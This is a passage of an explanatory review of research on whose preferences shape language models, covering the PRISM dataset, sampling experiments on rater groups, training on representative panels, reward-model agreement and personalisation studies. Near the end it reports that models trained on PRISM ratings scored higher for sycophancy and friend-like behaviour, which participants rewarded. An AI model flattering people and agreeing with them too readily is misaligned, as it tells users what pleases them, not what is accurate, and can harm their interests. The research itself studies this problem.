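*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) tested models on marketing ideas and found that neither the age nor the gender of raters significantly changed the rankings. Preferences differed modestly by country, with Americans favouring OpenAI's o3, and Australians and Britons tending to prefer DeepSeek Chat. The models' ratings were close together, which left little room for groups to disagree.

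Language seems to produce larger differences. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) split about 89,000 Arena votes by prompt language. When they ranked the models within separate language families, the overall top five moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grouping votes by language also separated the models much more sharply than grouping them at random. PRISM's regional analysis doesn't include this comparison with random groups.

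But some of these groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, and the researchers tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to build it. The small samples and the reused votes both make the differences between groups look larger. The Arena data also do not identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues could not tell disagreement between people from inconsistent votes by the same person. Language groups are also not the same as cultural groups. A model may rank low on Polish prompts because it writes poor Polish, not because Polish speakers have different values.

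If groups prefer different models, an evaluation can choose a mix of models instead of a single winner. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a mix that would perform as well as possible in the group it served worst. Their starting method selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro when applied to all the Arena votes. When they split the votes into four language groups and protected the worst-served group, the method selected four models. On held-out votes, this mix won more often than the single winner in the groups where that model had done worst, and slightly less often where it had done best. The same pattern appeared in HUMAINE when they grouped people by ethnicity.

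## What happens when one group's ratings choose the model for everyone

Developers collect ratings from some people and then offer the resulting model to everybody. In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues examined how this affects people who gave no ratings. They let samples of raters choose among the 21 finished models and measured how well each choice suited other people. Ideally, they would have trained a model on the ratings of, say, 100 American men and measured how well it suited American women, but that was beyond the scope of their paper.

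### How the experiment worked

The main version uses the census-representative US sample, which the researchers had trimmed to 230 people. They drew raters from it in seven ways. In four, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample. In the other three, they drew 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 and over.

For each draw, the researchers averaged the scores each person gave each model in opening turns, then averaged the results across the people drawn. The model with the highest average became the choice for everyone. They then measured its "welfare", meaning how well it suited a group, for the whole sample, for non-White people, for people under 45 and for everyone except men.

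The PRISM paper measured a group's welfare in two ways: the average score its members gave the model, and how often they gave it the top score when its answer was among those on their screen. Both measures exclude people who had never seen the model.

Repeating the draws shows how often each scheme picks each model, and so how likely it is to produce high or low welfare. Kirk and colleagues compared schemes using first-order stochastic dominance. Scheme A dominates scheme B if, for any minimum level of welfare, A is at least as likely as B to pick a model that reaches it. This test is stricter than comparing averages, because a scheme with a better average may still produce more very bad outcomes. Even when A dominates B, a particular sample drawn under A can lead to a worse choice than one drawn under B.

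### What the samples chose

Smaller samples of raters more often chose a model that gave people lower welfare, and larger samples from the whole population appeared to dominate smaller ones. Choosing raters from a single group tended to lower the welfare of people outside it. For the US sample as a whole, drawing 100 raters from everyone dominated drawing 100 men.

The effect of sample size follows partly from how the best model for the whole sample is defined. It is the one that everyone's ratings together place highest, so a larger draw is more likely to identify it. Small draws also contain few ratings of each model, which makes their choices noisier.

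When samples of 100 White people chose the model, average welfare across the whole population appeared to be higher than when representative samples of 100 chose it, but non-White people were worse off.

No model was most people's first choice. In the US sample, the most successful model got the top score 45% of the time it appeared. It usually appeared with three others, so chance would give it about 25%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single model to satisfy everyone.

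That seems right, but a model that comes first only 45% of the time can still be preferred by most people over each rival in a one-on-one comparison. Suppose each model has a fixed strength and people choose it in proportion to that strength. A model that beats each of three equally strong rivals 71% of the time would then come first of the four only about 45% of the time. Some of the remaining 55% is also noise in people's scores.

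### How White raters could do better on average

An invented example shows how choosing a model by the ratings of a sample from the majority can raise the average while harming a minority. The figures are average scores out of 100.

| | Majority (70% of people) | Minority (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 40 | 68.0 |
| Model Y | 68 | 65 | 67.1 |

A sample of 100 people from the majority will almost always pick X, because the majority prefers it by 12 points. A mixed sample of 100 will contain about 30 people from the minority, but the number varies by chance, and Y comes out ahead when there are 33 or more. This happens in about 29% of samples even if everyone's scores match their group's average, and more often if individual scores vary.

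The majority-only samples therefore do better on the average for everyone. They nearly always give 68, while the mixed samples sometimes give 67.1. But they nearly always leave the minority with 40, whereas the mixed samples give the minority about 47 on average. Compared with the mixed samples, the majority-only samples raise the population's average by about 0.3 points and lower the minority's by about 7.

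In this example, a mixed sample helps the minority only when it wrongly gives Y the higher average score. A much larger mixed sample would favour X almost every time. Making the raters representative does not protect a minority if the model with the highest average score is still chosen. A rule based on the worst-served group, like the method of Khalaf and colleagues, would favour Y.

Something like this may explain the PRISM result, but so may chance, because the non-White part of a sample of 230 is small.

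### How much the experiment can support

The average score assumes that everyone uses the slider in the same way, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the analysis using how often people chose each model, both to pick the winner and to measure welfare. Participants had also seen different models, so they filled in the missing ratings with estimates based on the existing ones, much as a film website predicts what a user will like. Finally, they repeated the experiment with the UK sample. The results were similar each time, so they probably don't depend on how people use the slider, which models each participant happened to see, or something peculiar to the American participants.

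The researchers acknowledge that, even with these checks, groups may have chosen different models because they had different conversations. They also warn that the samples are too small to be representative on characteristics they did not measure, so an apparent difference between groups may be noise.

Another problem is that the same scores are used both to choose the model and to measure people's welfare under it. A draw of 100 from 230 people, with repeats allowed, contains about 81 different people, so roughly a third of the population whose welfare is measured also helped choose the model. If a model happened to get easy prompts from those people, the inflated scores raise both its chance of being chosen and the measured welfare.

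The researchers use the same people's ratings to choose a model and to measure welfare. When they measure the welfare of everyone except men, this gives mixed samples an unfair advantage over all-male ones, because only the mixed samples include some of the people being assessed. Some of the apparent harm to outsiders could therefore arise even if men and women had identical preferences. Choosing the model with half of the participants and measuring welfare in the other half would remove this advantage.

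Choosing among finished models can also hide differences that would matter in training. If two groups want different things that none of the 21 models offers, both may pick the same model, and excluding one group's ratings will seem harmless. Training could produce a model that suits one group much better and the other much worse, or one that works reasonably well for both.

### Training models on different people's ratings

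The researchers behind *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* came closer to the missing experiment by training models on different parts of PRISM. They used DPO to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ratings from three sets of people:

- all 1,394 participants with usable ratings;
- the 230 people in the trimmed US sample;
- a panel of 145 people, drawn by a lottery with quotas to match American adults on seven characteristics, including religion and education.

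A fourth copy learned from everyone's ratings, with more weight on those from people more likely to be picked for such a panel. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles, which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier study.

The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons and beat the model trained on the US sample in 57.6%. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0%.

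The small gain from weighting suggests that representativeness explains only part of the panel's success. The researchers prove that weighted training has the same objective as training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the main cause, weighting should have helped about as much as the panel did. The panel's larger advantage may come from the particular 145 people in it. Repetition may also have contributed, since training went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full set only twice. However, the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers trained the panel's model for fewer steps.

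Only 56 of the 145 panel members had joined PRISM through its US study. An AI judge also assessed the answers, so the experiment does not show how much people outside the panel would have liked them.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, addressed the problem of groups having different conversations by having 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers from a shared pool, all to prompts about gender. They then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants.

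Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave more emotionally aware answers than those trained on conservatives', as did models trained on White people's ratings compared with Black people's. GPT-4o mini scored the answers, and the differences were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points, compared with 16 points when they kept only the majority rating for each answer. This study is better evidence than PRISM that the raters' identity affects a trained model, but neither study had members of one group rate a model trained on another group's ratings.

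Reward models, which predict raters' judgements, also differ in whose opinions they match. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven existing reward models. The study converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages, then compared these with the answers people preferred. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Agreement varied much more between reward models than between demographic groups.

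On a set of American opinion surveys, the seven models' rankings of which groups they matched best were mostly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were less similar on PRISM, where correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the characteristic. A group's match on PRISM also partly depends on what its members talked about. The seven models differ in size and design as well as in training data, so Elle cannot attribute the differences to the people who supplied the ratings.

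### One model for everyone, or one for each person?

A reward model trained on everyone's ratings can seem accurate overall while failing a minority. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAFO*, using a benchmark where some styles of preference are much more common than others. A standard reward model predicted 72% of choices overall, but its accuracy was 79% for the majority and only 31% for the minority. Guessing would get 50% right, so the model was often applying the majority's taste to people who wanted the opposite.

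Zhao and colleagues then trained a specialist model for each group and used the specialists to train a single model, which also received information about each user. Accuracy for the minority rose to 74% and barely changed for the majority. Such a model can make different predictions for different people, so the choice between X and Y in the invented example doesn't arise.

A personalised reward model was also about as accurate for rare kinds of PRISM participant as for common ones. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an accuracy of 65.3% over all test cases and 65.2% when each type of participant counted equally, regardless of its size.

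*PRISM-X* tested personalisation on real people. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries, and each talked with four unnamed models side by side in every type of conversation. All the models used Llama 3.1 8B, except for some of the prompted versions.

| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Later rating compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
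| Trained on all PRISM ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Llama with a description of the person in its instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Training on PRISM helped, but adapting the model to each person added little. The two trained models' ratings differed by a statistically significant 1.5 points, but there was no significant difference in how often people ranked each one first after a full conversation. If people's preferences were very different, a model trained on everyone's ratings might suit nobody well, but that did not happen.

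Kirk and colleagues suggest one reason personalisation added so little. People who return to the same subjects may already get suitable answers from the shared model, because it has learned what people who ask about those subjects tend to like.

Length also explains part of the benefit of training. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for ordinary Llama. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being someone's favourite by about 1.6. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a clear advantage over ordinary Llama, while the shared model lost more of its advantage.

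PRISM-X still doesn't show what happens to people whose ratings a developer leaves out. The returning participants had all contributed to the training data, and the researchers did not train a model on one group alone.

### Whether the preferred model is the better one

All these measures of welfare are based on what people say they like. Kirk and colleagues (2024) doubt that satisfying preferences is the same as making people or societies better off. People may be short-sighted or lack information, for example if they want a model to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. People's preferences may also conflict, as when some want a model to argue against "woke" views and others want it to stay neutral.

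PRISM-X gives these doubts some support. An AI grader scored the models trained on PRISM 0.5 points higher for sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them too readily) and 0.6 points higher for behaving like a friend rather than a tool, both on 10-point scales. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The experiment was too short to show whether these traits harmed people, but it does show how training on quick ratings can strengthen behaviour that may not be good for them.

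The 2024 paper also describes participation in such studies as "thin", because raters usually get no share of the benefits or profits from the models they help train. It argues that for participation to be effective, people must be heard as well as asked. A representative sample determines only who is asked, and the developer still decides how to combine the ratings and whether to act on them.

If AI systems replaced human raters, nobody would be asked what they prefer. To test how well this works, the PRISM-X researchers had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models, it ranked them in the same overall order as the real participants did.

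GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. Given the transcripts of a participant's conversations, it identified their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. In its own conversations, GPT-4o favoured whichever model came first in the list, and it avoided subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. A newer model or a better method might do better, but this simulation missed many of the differences between people that PRISM was designed to record.
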